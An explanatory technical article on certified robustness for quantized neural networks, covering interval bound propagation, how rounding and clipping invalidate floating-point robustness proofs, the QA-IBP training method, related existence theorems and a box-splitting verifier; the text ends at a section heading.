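# Certified training for quantized neural networks

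## Why does a robustness proof not survive quantization?

Certified training produces neural networks whose answers come with a mathematical guarantee. Usually the network classifies images, and the guarantee is that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the class the network assigns. Quantization replaces the trained network's 32-bit real-number arithmetic with arithmetic on small integers, often of eight bits, so that the network uses less memory and energy. This is standard practice on phones and embedded devices. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer designed for 8-bit networks.

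Researchers normally prove the robustness guarantee for the floating-point network that ordinary training produces. The device runs the integer network, a rounded copy whose weights and intermediate values (activations) are low-bit integers. This copy is a different mathematical function, so the proof does not apply to it.

### What a certificate covers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that a person would barely notice but that makes a classifier pick the wrong class. Ruling out such changes requires defining which ones count. The common choice is the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by the largest amount it adds to or subtracts from any single input value. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest such amount allowed. In a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 255, a radius of one pixel step lets each pixel independently go up by one, go down by one or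 stay the same. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write this radius as 1/255. Even this radius allows up to 3^784 (roughly 10^374) variants of a 28-by-28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which is too many to check one by one.

A network f is robust at an input x with correct class y if it assigns y to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Certification requires a proof of this robustness. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust within radius ε.

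The difference between robust and provably robust is large in practice. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by the popular method of attacking it during training and teaching it to classify the attacked images correctly. It reached 88.67% standard accuracy and withstood a strong attack on 72.41% of the test images at a radius of 2/255. Yet their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.

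Certified training tries to produce networks that a verifier can handle. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores badly. For robustness the quantity to lower is the worst loss anywhere within the radius, and computing that exactly is NP-hard. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the substitute that the field uses, an upper bound that is cheap to compute:

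max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ≤ L_ver

Training then minimizes L_ver. The true worst case cannot exceed this bound, so a low enough bound proves robustness.

Most current methods get their bound from interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned it into a practical training method. It starts from the interval x − ε to x + ε for each input value and needs only two rules. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. Then

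μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs dropped. For an activation function h that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), apply the function to both ends:

lower_new = h(lower) and upper_new = h(upper)

Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each input has centre 0 and radius 1, so the sum has centre 0 and radius 2 and lies in [−2, 2]. ReLU maps this interval to [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again. So y is nonnegative for every allowed input.

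At the last layer the network has one score, or logit, per class. The proof succeeds if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class. For training, Gowal and colleagues compute the loss on the worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower bound and all the others at their upper bounds. They combine this with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input. During training, they gradually increase the weight of the worst-case loss and slowly raise ε from zero. The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

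Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it ignores dependencies between neurons. For example, the difference between a neuron and an exact copy of it is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives it a range twice as wide as the neuron's own. Networks trained with these bounds adapt so that the bounds become tight, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the best methods in 2026 still build on IBP. However, this training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained at 2/255 was 64.41%, from a network with 78.82% standard accuracy, while ordinary training with the same architecture reached 91.27%. At 8/255, the same method gave 35.41% certified and 54.28% standard accuracy. All of these figures are for floating-point networks, and the certified training results are probably too high because researchers in this field often tune the training settings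 on the test images, which Kaulen and colleagues showed inflates results.

### Rounding and clipping

To store real numbers as integers one needs a dictionary between the two. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the one in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices. A stored integer q stands for the real number

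r = S(q − Z)

Here S, the scale, is the size of one step, and Z, the zero-point, is the integer that represents zero. Quantizing a real number means dividing it by S, rounding to the nearest integer, adding Z, and clipping the result to the range the format can hold.

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) works through an example with a scale of 0.1, a zero-point of 10 and the 8-bit range from 0 to 255. Dividing 3.75 by the scale gives 37.5, which rounds to 38, and adding the zero-point gives the stored integer, 48. Converting 48 back gives 3.8, an error of 0.05. The number 30 would need the integer 310, which is above the maximum, so it is stored as 255. That converts back to 24.5, an error of 5.5. This clipping is called saturation. Rounding error is at most half the scale (here 0.05), whereas saturation error grows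 as the number gets further outside the representable range.

Errors of both kinds can enter at every layer. In the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, the device multiplies 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, which is large enough to hold the sum. It then requantizes the sum to eight bits for the next layer by multiplying it by a fixed factor computed from the scales, rounding, and saturating to the range from 0 to 255. Much of the work on proofs for integer networks uses a simpler fixed-point version, in which the factor is a power of two, so the device shifts the bits to the right and drops the fraction. Later layers multiply the errors introduced by earlier ones.

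Post-training quantization, one of the two main ways to produce an integer network, rounds a network after training. Jacob and colleagues found that this works well enough for large models but makes small ones considerably less accurate, for example when one outlying weight increases the scale and so makes the grid too coarse for the other weights.

Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The training program keeps the weights in floating point and imitates the integer network by rounding at each step, a technique called fake quantization. Because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, its gradient is zero there and can't guide the weight updates. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual workaround,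 the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients.

Both routes aim for good accuracy on test data. A robustness certificate is a guarantee about particular inputs, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that neither route provides such a guarantee.

### How a valid proof fails

Suppose IBP proves that, within some radius of an image, the correct class always scores at least 2.9 and its only rival at most 2.6. The floating-point network is then certified with a margin of 0.3. If the integer network rounds scores down to whole numbers, both classes score 2 at the worst point, and the network needs a rule to break the tie. A common rule, which Lechner and colleagues also adopt, picks the class with the lowest index. If the correct class is number 7 and the rival is number 3, the network wrongly outputs class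 3. Rounding to the nearest integer does not help, since both scores become 3.

The proof was correct throughout. It simply concerned numbers that the device never compares.

On its own, rounding the final scores can turn a lead into a tie, but it cannot put the lower score ahead, and a lead of one full step or more always survives. Rounding in the earlier layers has no such limits, because it shifts the scores before they are compared. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give a 4-bit example, with steps of 1/15, in which this reverses the outcome.

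In the floating-point network, the first class scores ReLU(0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.63). For the input (0.7, 0), this is exactly zero, so the second class wins with a score of 0.01. The integer version rounds 0.7 to 11/15 and 0.9 to 14/15, which raises their product from 0.63 to about 0.684. The scheme leaves the bias unrounded, so subtracting 0.63 leaves about 0.054. The next layer rounds this up to one quantization step, about 0.067, and the first class now wins without any adversarial change to the input.

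Henzinger and colleagues point out that one set of weights defines several functions, depending on the arithmetic: an idealized one over the real numbers, one in 32-bit floating point, and one for each integer format. A property proved for one of these functions need not hold for another. Even before quantization, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because most verifiers reason about real numbers and ignore floating-point rounding. Jia and Rinard exploited this tiny discrepancy to construct adversarial inputs for a network that a verifier had passed as robust. The discrepancy is larger when the network is quantized to eight bits or fewer.

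### How often it happens

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) started this line of work with *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* They were the first to show that quantizing a network can remove or create robustness, and they counted how often this happened in a real classifier.

Their main network was small, with 890 neurons: 784 inputs for the pixels of an MNIST digit, two hidden layers of 64 and 32, and ten outputs. They used ordinary training, not certified training, and then applied post-training quantization at each width from 6 to 10 bits, keeping the input pixels at their original eight bits. They used the first 300 test images, with a radius of one pixel step for 200 of them and two for the other 100.

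To get an exact answer for each integer network, they translated every multiplication, shift and clipping operation into a logical formula over bits that holds only if an attack exists, and gave it to a solver called Boolector. This is a complete verifier, meaning that with enough time it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits and nearly nine hours at 10 bits. For the original network they used Reluplex, a complete verifier for real-number arithmetic. At least one run hit the time limit on 56 images, which left 244 images with an answer for every version of the network.

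| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust | Robust before quantization, vulnerable after | Vulnerable before, robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% (61 images) | 3.3% (8) |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% (16) | 1.6% (4) |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% (7) | 0.4% (1) |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) |
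| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

At 6 bits, then, a proof about the original network would have given false assurance for a quarter of the images. But the 6-bit network had also become a poor classifier. It got 52 more images wrong than the original did, even with no perturbation, and it was robust on 53 fewer. The figures suggest that a misclassified image counts as vulnerable here. If so, most of the 61 lost images are ones that the rounded network misclassifies without any perturbation, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught.

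The 7-bit row is more worrying because robustness fell by 12 images while standard accuracy fell by only 7. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have underestimated the damage. Giacobbe and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their classifier, which exceeded 90% standard accuracy at 7 bits but needed 9 bits to exceed 90% robustness.

The total number of robust images rises with the number of bits and then levels off, but robustness does not rise steadily for every single image. The team found some images on which the 7-bit network was robust but the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were vulnerable, and others that were vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8.

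A robustness proof can fail after quantization because rounding changes the network's outputs, and added precision does not always move them in the same direction. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 when rounded to the nearest half, 1/4 to the nearest quarter, and 3/8 to the nearest eighth. Giacobbe and colleagues built a toy network in which one output takes these three values with one, two and three fractional bits. With the boundary between the classes in the right place, the two-bit version can be attacked, while the one-bit and three-bit versions are robust. So a developer cannot verify the 10-bit or real-valued version and infer that the 8-bit version is safe, or verify the 8-bit version and infer that the others are.

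Attacking the integer network is faster than verifying it, but it misses some vulnerable images. The team ran a gradient-based attack designed for quantized networks on the same 244 images. At 10 bits, it succeeded on every vulnerable image. At 7 bits, it missed 1.6% of the 244 images, about four, which is more than a tenth of the vulnerable ones. Attacks computed on the original network were also unreliable, since 20% of them had no effect on the 9-bit and 10-bit versions.

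Quantization also affects properties other than robustness. A second experiment examined how much a network's prediction of a student's mathematics score could change if only the student's gender changed. The tightest limit on that change was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the mean test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout.

It is less clear how far these counts apply to certified training. The network was tiny for image classification, and its radii of one and two pixel steps are far below the 0.1 and 0.3 of the pixel range at which researchers usually test certified floating-point networks on MNIST. Certified training also widens the margin between the correct class and the others, which may leave more room for rounding error. However, Giacobbe and colleagues counted a tie as a win for the original class, so the example with 2 and 2 would have passed their test.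 A stricter rule could only have increased the number of vulnerable images. Even one such image at 10 bits is enough to show that the robustness of the original network does not guarantee the robustness of the integer one.

This gap remains in recent work. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets a network's owner prove to an outsider, without revealing the weights, that the network passed a robustness check. The cryptography requires integers, so PANDA quantizes both the network and the check. In its designers' tests, PANDA accepted every claim that the unquantized check had accepted, but they say they have not established that acceptance implies robustness of the quantized network.

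Lechner and colleagues started from the 2020 result and reasoned that if a robustness proof must be about the integer network, training should aim for that proof from the start. Their quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP) therefore propagates intervals through the integer network's rounding and clipping during training.

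## How does quantization-aware interval bound propagation train a network?

Lechner and colleagues published QA-IBP in 2023 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, and described it as the first method for training certifiably robust integer networks. It builds on the interval training of Gowal and colleagues and uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding operation.

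### One integer layer

Each neuron in an integer layer takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of the previous layer and computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

q = ⌊M · s⌋

y = σ(min(2^N − 1, q))

Here s is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias b. Requantization turns s into q by multiplying it by a fixed factor M and rounding down, written ⌊ ⌋. The neuron then caps q at 2^N − 1, the largest number N bits can hold, and applies the activation function σ. With ReLU, the output y is an integer between 0 and 2^N − 1.

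The factor M is needed because multiplying two scaled integers changes the scale. In the MNIST network of Lechner and colleagues, activations come in steps of 1/32 and weights in steps of 1/64, so their products come in steps of 1/2048. Multiplying the sum by M = 1/64 returns it to steps of 1/32. The team chose these formats before training, and training did not change them.

For example, a neuron might have weights 3 and −2, bias 4, M = 1/2 and a four-bit output from 0 to 15. For the inputs 10 and 5, the sum is 30 − 10 + 4 = 24. Multiplying by M gives 12, which needs no rounding or clipping, so the neuron outputs 12.

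### The same layer with intervals

QA-IBP replaces each input by an interval and computes a lower and an upper bound for the output. The linear part is the same as in ordinary IBP: the weights and bias act on the centres of the inputs, and the weights without their minus signs act on the radii. This gives the sum s a centre μ and a radius r, so s lies between μ − r and μ + r. QA-IBP then applies the integer steps to both ends separately:

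lower_q = ⌊M(μ − r)⌋ and upper_q = ⌊M(μ + r)⌋

lower_y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, lower_q)) and upper_y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, upper_q))

For the example neuron, the sum has centre 24. Its radius is 3 + 2 = 5 times the perturbation radius.

| Perturbation radius | Sum | After halving and rounding down | After clipping | Ends that pass a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 12 | both |
| 1 | [19, 29] | [9, 14] | [9, 14] | both |
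| 2 | [14, 34] | [7, 17] | [7, 15] | lower end only |
| 5 | [−1, 49] | [−1, 24] | [0, 15] | neither |

At radius 1, ordinary IBP without rounding would give [9.5, 14.5]. But the inputs 9 and 6, which are within the radius, produce a sum of 19, which scales to 9.5, and the integer neuron rounds this down to 9. This output is below the lower bound of 9.5, so the bounds have to account for rounding.

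### Why the bounds are valid

The bounds are valid if every possible output of the neuron lies between them. Suppose each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. The product w_j x_j is smallest at x_j = l_j if the weight w_j is positive, and at x_j = u_j if it is negative. Adding these smallest products and the bias gives μ − r, so the sum cannot be any lower. In the example at radius 1, the lower bound is 3 × 9 − 2 × 6 + 4 = 19. The same argument with the largest products gives the upper bound.

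The remaining steps preserve order. If a ≤ b, then ⌊Ma⌋ ≤ ⌊Mb⌋, because M is positive and rounding down never reverses the order of two numbers. Capping both numbers at the same maximum also preserves their order, as does applying an activation function that never decreases. So if s lies between its two bounds, y lies between the values obtained by applying the same steps to those bounds. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the argument extends layer by layer to the whole network.

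Lechner and colleagues therefore allow only activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The absolute value, for example, maps both ends of the interval [−2, 2] to 2 but maps 0, which lies between them, to 0, so the values at the ends miss the lower bound.

The argument holds for any rounding rule that preserves order, including rounding to the nearest integer. However, the bounds must use the same rule as the device, since a neuron that rounds 14.5 up to 15 would exceed the upper bound of 14 in the example.

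### Testing the output

Like ordinary IBP, QA-IBP checks that the lower bound on the assigned class's final score is strictly above every other class's upper bound. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because ties go to the class with the lowest index, so the assigned class would still be chosen in a tie with any class that comes after it.

The test can still fail for a robust network, because interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. If the next layer subtracts one copy of the example neuron from another, the true result is always 0. But at radius 1 each copy has the interval [9, 14], so the computed difference is [−5, 5]. Tighter methods for floating-point networks track such dependencies with sloping lines or planes. Lechner and colleagues consider these methods less suitable for integer networks, whose outputs change in steps.

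Quantization-aware interval bound propagation recovers part of the lost precision at the last layer with a technique that Gowal and colleagues call eliding the last layer. It subtracts the rival class's weights from those of the correct class, then bounds the difference between their scores. Suppose a hidden neuron h has the interval [9, 14], the correct class scores h + 1, and its rival scores h. Bounded separately, the scores lie in [10, 15] and [9, 14], which overlap, so the test fails. Subtracting the weights first cancels h and shows that the correct class always leads by exactly 1. The technique cannot repair a dependency that arises in an earlier layer. If the two scores depend on two identical neurons instead of one shared neuron, the bound on the lead is [−4, 6].

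Eliding the last layer of an integer network is valid if the device compares the wide sums directly. If the device requantizes the final scores before comparing them, rounding can turn a lead of less than one step into a tie, and two high scores can saturate at the same maximum. The proof must then establish a lead of at least one full output step and rule out saturation.

### The loss

For an image with correct class c, QA-IBP minimizes

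L = sum over every other class i of max(0, upper_i − lower_c)

Each term of the loss measures how far a rival class's upper bound rises above the correct class's lower bound. Suppose the correct class has bounds [9, 14] and its two rivals have [6, 11] and [2, 8]. The first rival contributes 11 − 9 = 2 and the second contributes nothing, so the loss is 2. To reduce it, training raises the correct class's lower bound or lowers the first rival's upper bound.

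Changing the weights changes these bounds by moving an interval's centre or changing its radius. The radius of the sum is the perturbation radius times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so smaller weights give tighter bounds. At a perturbation radius of 1, changing the example neuron's weights from 3 and −2 to 2 and −1 would reduce the radius of its sum from 5 to 3. Smaller weights also make the neuron respond less to real differences between images, which is one way interval training can reduce accuracy.

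Gowal and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows but never reaches zero. The QA-IBP loss reaches zero once the proof succeeds, so it no longer drives training to widen the lead. For example, if training lowered the rivals' upper bounds to 8 and 7 while the correct class's lower bound stayed at 9, the QA-IBP loss would be zero, but cross-entropy on the same three scores would still be 0.41.

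At an exact tie between the bounds, the test fails although the loss is zero. The formula that Lechner and colleagues use still has a nonzero gradient at that point, so training continues until the lead is at least one step. The loss gives no incentive for a larger lead. Matching training to deployment is therefore more important, because even a small difference in how the device rounds may invalidate a certificate with a margin of one step.

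QA-IBP also drops the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, so its loss depends only on the bounds. Gowal and colleagues keep this term and give it the same weight as the worst-case loss by the end of training.

### Gradients through rounding and clipping

The straight-through estimator replaces the rounding function with a smoother one, usually the identity, when the program computes gradients. *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* (Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini, 2022) helps justify this by showing that common replacement functions equal the average output of the rounding function when its input contains random noise. For example, if we add a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 to 2.3 and round down, we get 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, which averages 2.3. The average output always equals the input, so this noise gives the identity function,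 with slope 1.

QA-IBP uses this slope of 1 for rescaling and rounding together. In the integer formula, multiplying by M = 1/2 halves the slope, but only because M changes the unit: 24 steps of 1/64 are the same amount as 12 steps of 1/32. A simulated integer network stores the amounts rather than the step counts, so 1 is the appropriate slope.

The training program also rounds the weights and biases before it computes the bounds, again using the straight-through estimator. The bounds therefore always describe a network with integer weights. As in other quantization-aware training, the program keeps floating-point weights too and applies the updates to those, because each update is so small that rounding would erase it. Lechner and colleagues trained with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0001, which moves a weight by roughly that amount per training step. A weight on a grid of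 1/64 needs about 150 such steps in one direction to reach the next grid value.

Clipping, however, keeps its true slope, which is 1 inside the representable range and 0 outside. At radius 2, the upper end of the example neuron's interval has reached the maximum of 15, so only the lower end still passes a gradient. At radius 5, both ends are outside the range, so small changes to the weights leave the bounds at [0, 15] and no gradient passes. In ordinary quantization-aware training, the same neuron would still pass a gradient, because its actual output of 12 is well inside the range. Lechner and colleagues traced failed training runs on larger networks and harder images to this loss of gradients.

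One could let gradients pass through the clipping too. Spallanzani and colleagues tested replacement functions of several shapes on CIFAR-10 and found that the shape had at most a minor effect on accuracy. But they trained on ordinary activations, so their result may not hold for intervals, where an endpoint can leave the range even though the activation stays inside.

### Pre-training and the growing radius

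Lechner and colleagues first train the network on ordinary activations, without intervals, for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, so that it can already classify images when training on the interval loss begins. They then train on the bounds for a total of 5 million steps, with 512 images per step, and increase the perturbation radius linearly from 0 to 4 pixel steps.

At radius 0, both bounds of every neuron equal its activation, so the loss just penalizes wrong classifications. As the radius grows, the intervals widen, and training can adjust the weights before the bounds reach the limits of the format. If training started at the full radius, many neurons could be in the same state as the example neuron at radius 5.

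For the first quarter of this rise, the radius is below one pixel step. No other integer image lies that close to the original, so a proof at such a radius would cover only the original image. These small radii serve only to make training gradual.

At the edge of the pixel range, the intervals include values that cannot occur. For example, a black pixel at radius 1 has the interval [−1, 1], although no pixel can be negative. The resulting bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because the intervals also include every possible pixel value within the radius.

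### Do robust integer networks exist?

Training can succeed only if a suitable network exists. Lechner and colleagues prove that one does when each input is a single number and any two data points are at least 2ε apart. Under these conditions, some integer network with ReLU activations gives every input less than ε from a data point the label of that point. Inputs exactly ε away are excluded because the midpoint between two data points 2ε apart might otherwise need two labels.

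For example, let the inputs be the integers from 0 to 15, with data points 3, 7 and 11 labelled 1, 2 and 1, and let ε = 2. The network must output 1 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, then 2 for 6, 7 and 8, and 1 again for 10, 11 and 12. It may output anything for the other inputs.

The proof constructs a network that works as a lookup table. On an integer grid, only finitely many inputs lie near each data point, so the network can have a separate detector for each. A detector for the input a, whose label is k, should output k if the network's input z equals a and 0 otherwise. Each detector uses five neurons in a single hidden layer, and the output neuron adds up the detectors' outputs. The example needs nine detectors and 45 hidden neurons. In general, the network's size grows with the number of data points times the number of inputs near each one.

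The formula printed for the detector contains an error. It is

k · (ReLU(z − a + 1) − ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(a − z) − ReLU(a − z − 1) − 1)

At z = a, the bracket is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, when it should be 1. It is zero for every input, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t, which reduces the bracket to (z − a + 1) − (z − a) − 1.

Replacing the third and fourth ReLU terms with ReLU(a − z + 1) − ReLU(a − z) fixes the problem, and the theorem then holds as long as the hidden neurons have enough bits. The bracket is now 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 at z = a, 2 − 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 one step above, and 0 − 0 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 one step below. It stays at zero further out. The hidden neurons may need one more bit than the inputs, since z − a + 1 can exceed the largest input by one and would otherwise saturate.

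The theorem does not cover images, which have hundreds of input values. Park, Park and Hwang (2024) prove in *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* that, for ReLU, sigmoid and several other common activation functions, networks in fixed-point arithmetic can represent every function from fixed-point vectors to fixed-point numbers, whatever the number of inputs. This holds even if every weight is 1 or −1. So if a labeling of the inputs is constant around each data point, some network computes it. Their networks round to the nearest value instead of down, and they keep the biases at higher precision than the weights, as many real integer networks do.

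### Robust networks that intervals cannot prove robust

Neither existence result shows that interval bounds can prove these networks robust. The lookup table, for example, outputs 1 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, but interval arithmetic treats its 45 hidden neurons as if they varied independently and gives output bounds of [−25, 27]. Clipping to the range from 0 to 15 leaves [0, 15], so the bounds don't exclude any possible output.

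A much smaller network handles the same data. Let it output 1 + u − v, where

u = min(1, ReLU(z − 4)) and v = min(1, ReLU(z − 8))

Here u and v are ordinary integer neurons with one-bit outputs, and interval bounds are enough to prove the output in all three cases. For inputs from 2 to 4, u and v are both 0, so the output bounds are [1, 1]. For inputs from 6 to 8, u is 1 and v is 0, so the bounds are [2, 2]. For inputs from 10 to 12, both are 1, so the bounds are [1, 1] again.

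Both networks are robust on this data, but interval bounds can prove this for only one. Provability therefore depends on how a network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself, which is why QA-IBP trains on the bounds directly. Saturation can also help a proof. In the small network, clipping shrinks the intervals of u and v to single values. But clipping also blocks gradients, so QA-IBP may have trouble finding such networks.

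Lechner and colleagues claim that their existence theorem fails in real-number arithmetic. They cite a result that Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* about the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1. According to Lechner and colleagues, no network with continuous activation functions can classify these points robustly at radius 1.

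Mirman and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic cannot prove any ReLU network classifies the three points robustly at every radius below 1. They also prove that for any labelled points on a line, a network that is robust in this sense exists.

For the three points, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is such a network. It equals 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. For inputs from −0.9 to 0.9, its minimum is 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU term separately, so it allows both to be 0.9 at once. This gives a lower bound of −0.8, which is too low to prove that the output is positive.

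A better real-valued network could succeed at radius 0.9, but no single network succeeds at every radius up to 1. A continuous function that is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside must be zero at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between them include that value. Here the value is zero, so the bounds for that interval do not establish the sign. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. If there are nine or more points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval bounds cannot prove any such network robust at radius 0.5.

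Integer inputs avoid the problem at the boundary because they cannot come arbitrarily close to it. In the example with data points at 3, 7 and 11, the inputs nearest to the boundary at 9 are 8 and 10, so the small network's output can change anywhere between them.

In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that floating-point networks can have exact interval bounds. The theorem applies to most common activation functions and to any target function with inputs between −1 and 1. It guarantees that there is a network whose bounds, for every box of inputs, equal the lowest and highest values that the target function, rounded to floating-point numbers, takes in that box. Earlier theorems about real-valued networks guaranteed only bounds arbitrarily close to exact.

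It follows that for any robust floating-point classifier, some network makes the same predictions on the data and can be proved robust at the same radius using intervals. So the expressive power of such networks does not explain why certified training loses accuracy. The cause could be, for example, the size of the networks or the difficulty of finding good weights.

The construction relies on rounding error. Its basic building block maps every number up to a threshold to one floating-point value and every larger number to the next, because rounding removes the differences within each group. An interval that lies entirely on one side of the threshold shrinks to a single value, as the intervals of u and v do above. Hwang and colleagues combine these blocks into detectors for boxes, then into detectors for arbitrary sets of inputs, and then into the target function.

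The theorem does not provide a practical way to train a network. The detector for a set of inputs contains a separate detector for every box inside the set, and for images the number of boxes is enormous. The theorem also covers floating-point formats, including some with only eight bits, but not integer formats. The construction probably carries over to integers, because a clipped integer neuron already acts as a threshold, but Hwang and colleagues do not prove this. Park and colleagues' theorem for fixed-point networks concerns outputs for single inputs, not interval bounds.

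## How is the trained integer network then verified?

After QA-IBP training, interval bounds prove many images robust, but not all. When they fail on an image, either an adversarial input exists or the bounds are too loose to rule one out. Lechner and colleagues built a verifier that tells these cases apart by splitting the set of allowed inputs into smaller pieces, on which the bounds are tighter. They present it as a complete verifier and as the first for integer networks that runs entirely on a GPU. Earlier complete verifiers rely on a general-purpose solver, which can't use a GPU.

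### Splitting the inputs

A box gives every pixel a lower and an upper limit and contains all images within those limits. The verifier keeps a stack of unchecked boxes, which at first holds only the box from x − ε to x + ε. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the top box off the stack and propagate its intervals through the integer network.
2. If the lower bound for the class assigned to x is above every other class's upper bound, discard the box, since no image in it can change the answer.
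3. Otherwise, search the box for a counterexample by gradient descent. If the search finds an image that the network puts in another class, stop and report that the network is vulnerable.
4. If the search finds nothing, cut the box in two across the pixel with the widest interval and put both parts on the stack.

If the stack becomes empty, the network is robust at x.

Step 3 searches with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that favours another class and moves any pixel that leaves the box back to its edge. The search runs on the simulated integer network, so it produces images that the device could receive. Running the network on such an image confirms the attack, but a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists.

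The first box includes images exactly ε away from x, although Lechner and colleagues formally define robustness only for images closer than ε. Including them is more sensible because pixels are whole numbers, so a radius of 1 under the formal definition would cover only the original image.

The earlier neuron, with weights 3 and −2, bias 4 and M = 1/2, has an output in [9, 14] for inputs within 1 of 10 and 5. If h and h′ are identical copies of it, and the first class scores h + 5 and its rival h′, then the first class always leads by 5. But the first class's lower bound and the rival's upper bound are both 14, so the strict test fails.

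Splitting the box along the first input gives one box where that input is 9 or 10 and another where it is 11. In the first box, the neuron's bounds are [9, 13], so the first class scores at least 14 and the other class at most 13. In the second box, the bounds are [12, 14], so the first class scores at least 17 and the other at most 14. Both boxes pass, so the proof is complete after three boxes.

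If the first class scored only h + 1, the test would pass only where the neuron's two bounds coincide, which here happens only in boxes containing a single input. There are nine allowed inputs, so the verifier would need eight cuts to separate them and examine 17 boxes in total.

### Does the procedure always finish?

The termination proof relies on the number of possible inputs being finite. Suppose a box contains n inputs and the verifier cuts it into boxes with a and b inputs. The total number of inputs stays the same, but the sum of the squared box sizes falls, because

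a² + b² = n² − 2ab

In the example, the first cut splits a box of nine inputs into boxes of six and three, and the sum of the squared box sizes falls from 81 to 45. Discarding a box also lowers the sum. Because the sum is a whole number and cannot be negative, it cannot keep falling forever, so the procedure must stop. The argument fails over the real numbers because a box contains infinitely many inputs.

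A finite search can still take a very long time. Splitting a box of n inputs into single inputs produces 2n − 1 boxes in total. For an MNIST image, n can be 3^784 at radius 1 and 9^784, or about 10^748, at radius 4. Lechner and colleagues therefore limited verification to 20 seconds per image and counted unfinished images as undecided.

The completeness proof also has a gap when two classes tie. Suppose the first class scores h and its rival scores h′. Every input then produces a tie, which the first class wins because it has the lower index, so the network is robust. But on the box that contains only the input (10, 5), both classes score 12, and the test fails because the first class's score is not above its rival's. The search finds no counterexample because none exists. The verifier should then split the box, but it can't split a single input into two smaller boxes.

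The published algorithm has no instruction for this case. If an implementation put the same box back on the stack, the sum of squares would stay the same and the loop would never end. The proof assumes that every cut produces two smaller boxes.

Either of two simple changes fixes this. When a box contains a single input, the verifier can run the network on it and check the class. Alternatively, the test can include the tie rule, so that the assigned class's lower bound need only equal, not exceed, the upper bound of any class with a higher index. For a single input the bounds are the exact scores, so this test gives the exact answer. With either change, the verifier proves the tied example robust after 17 boxes.

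The gap probably has little effect on the published results. It can leave a robust image undecided but cannot produce a false proof. Isolating a single image would also take at least one cut for nearly every pixel, and the verifier is unlikely to make that many cuts in 20 seconds.

### How much does splitting help?

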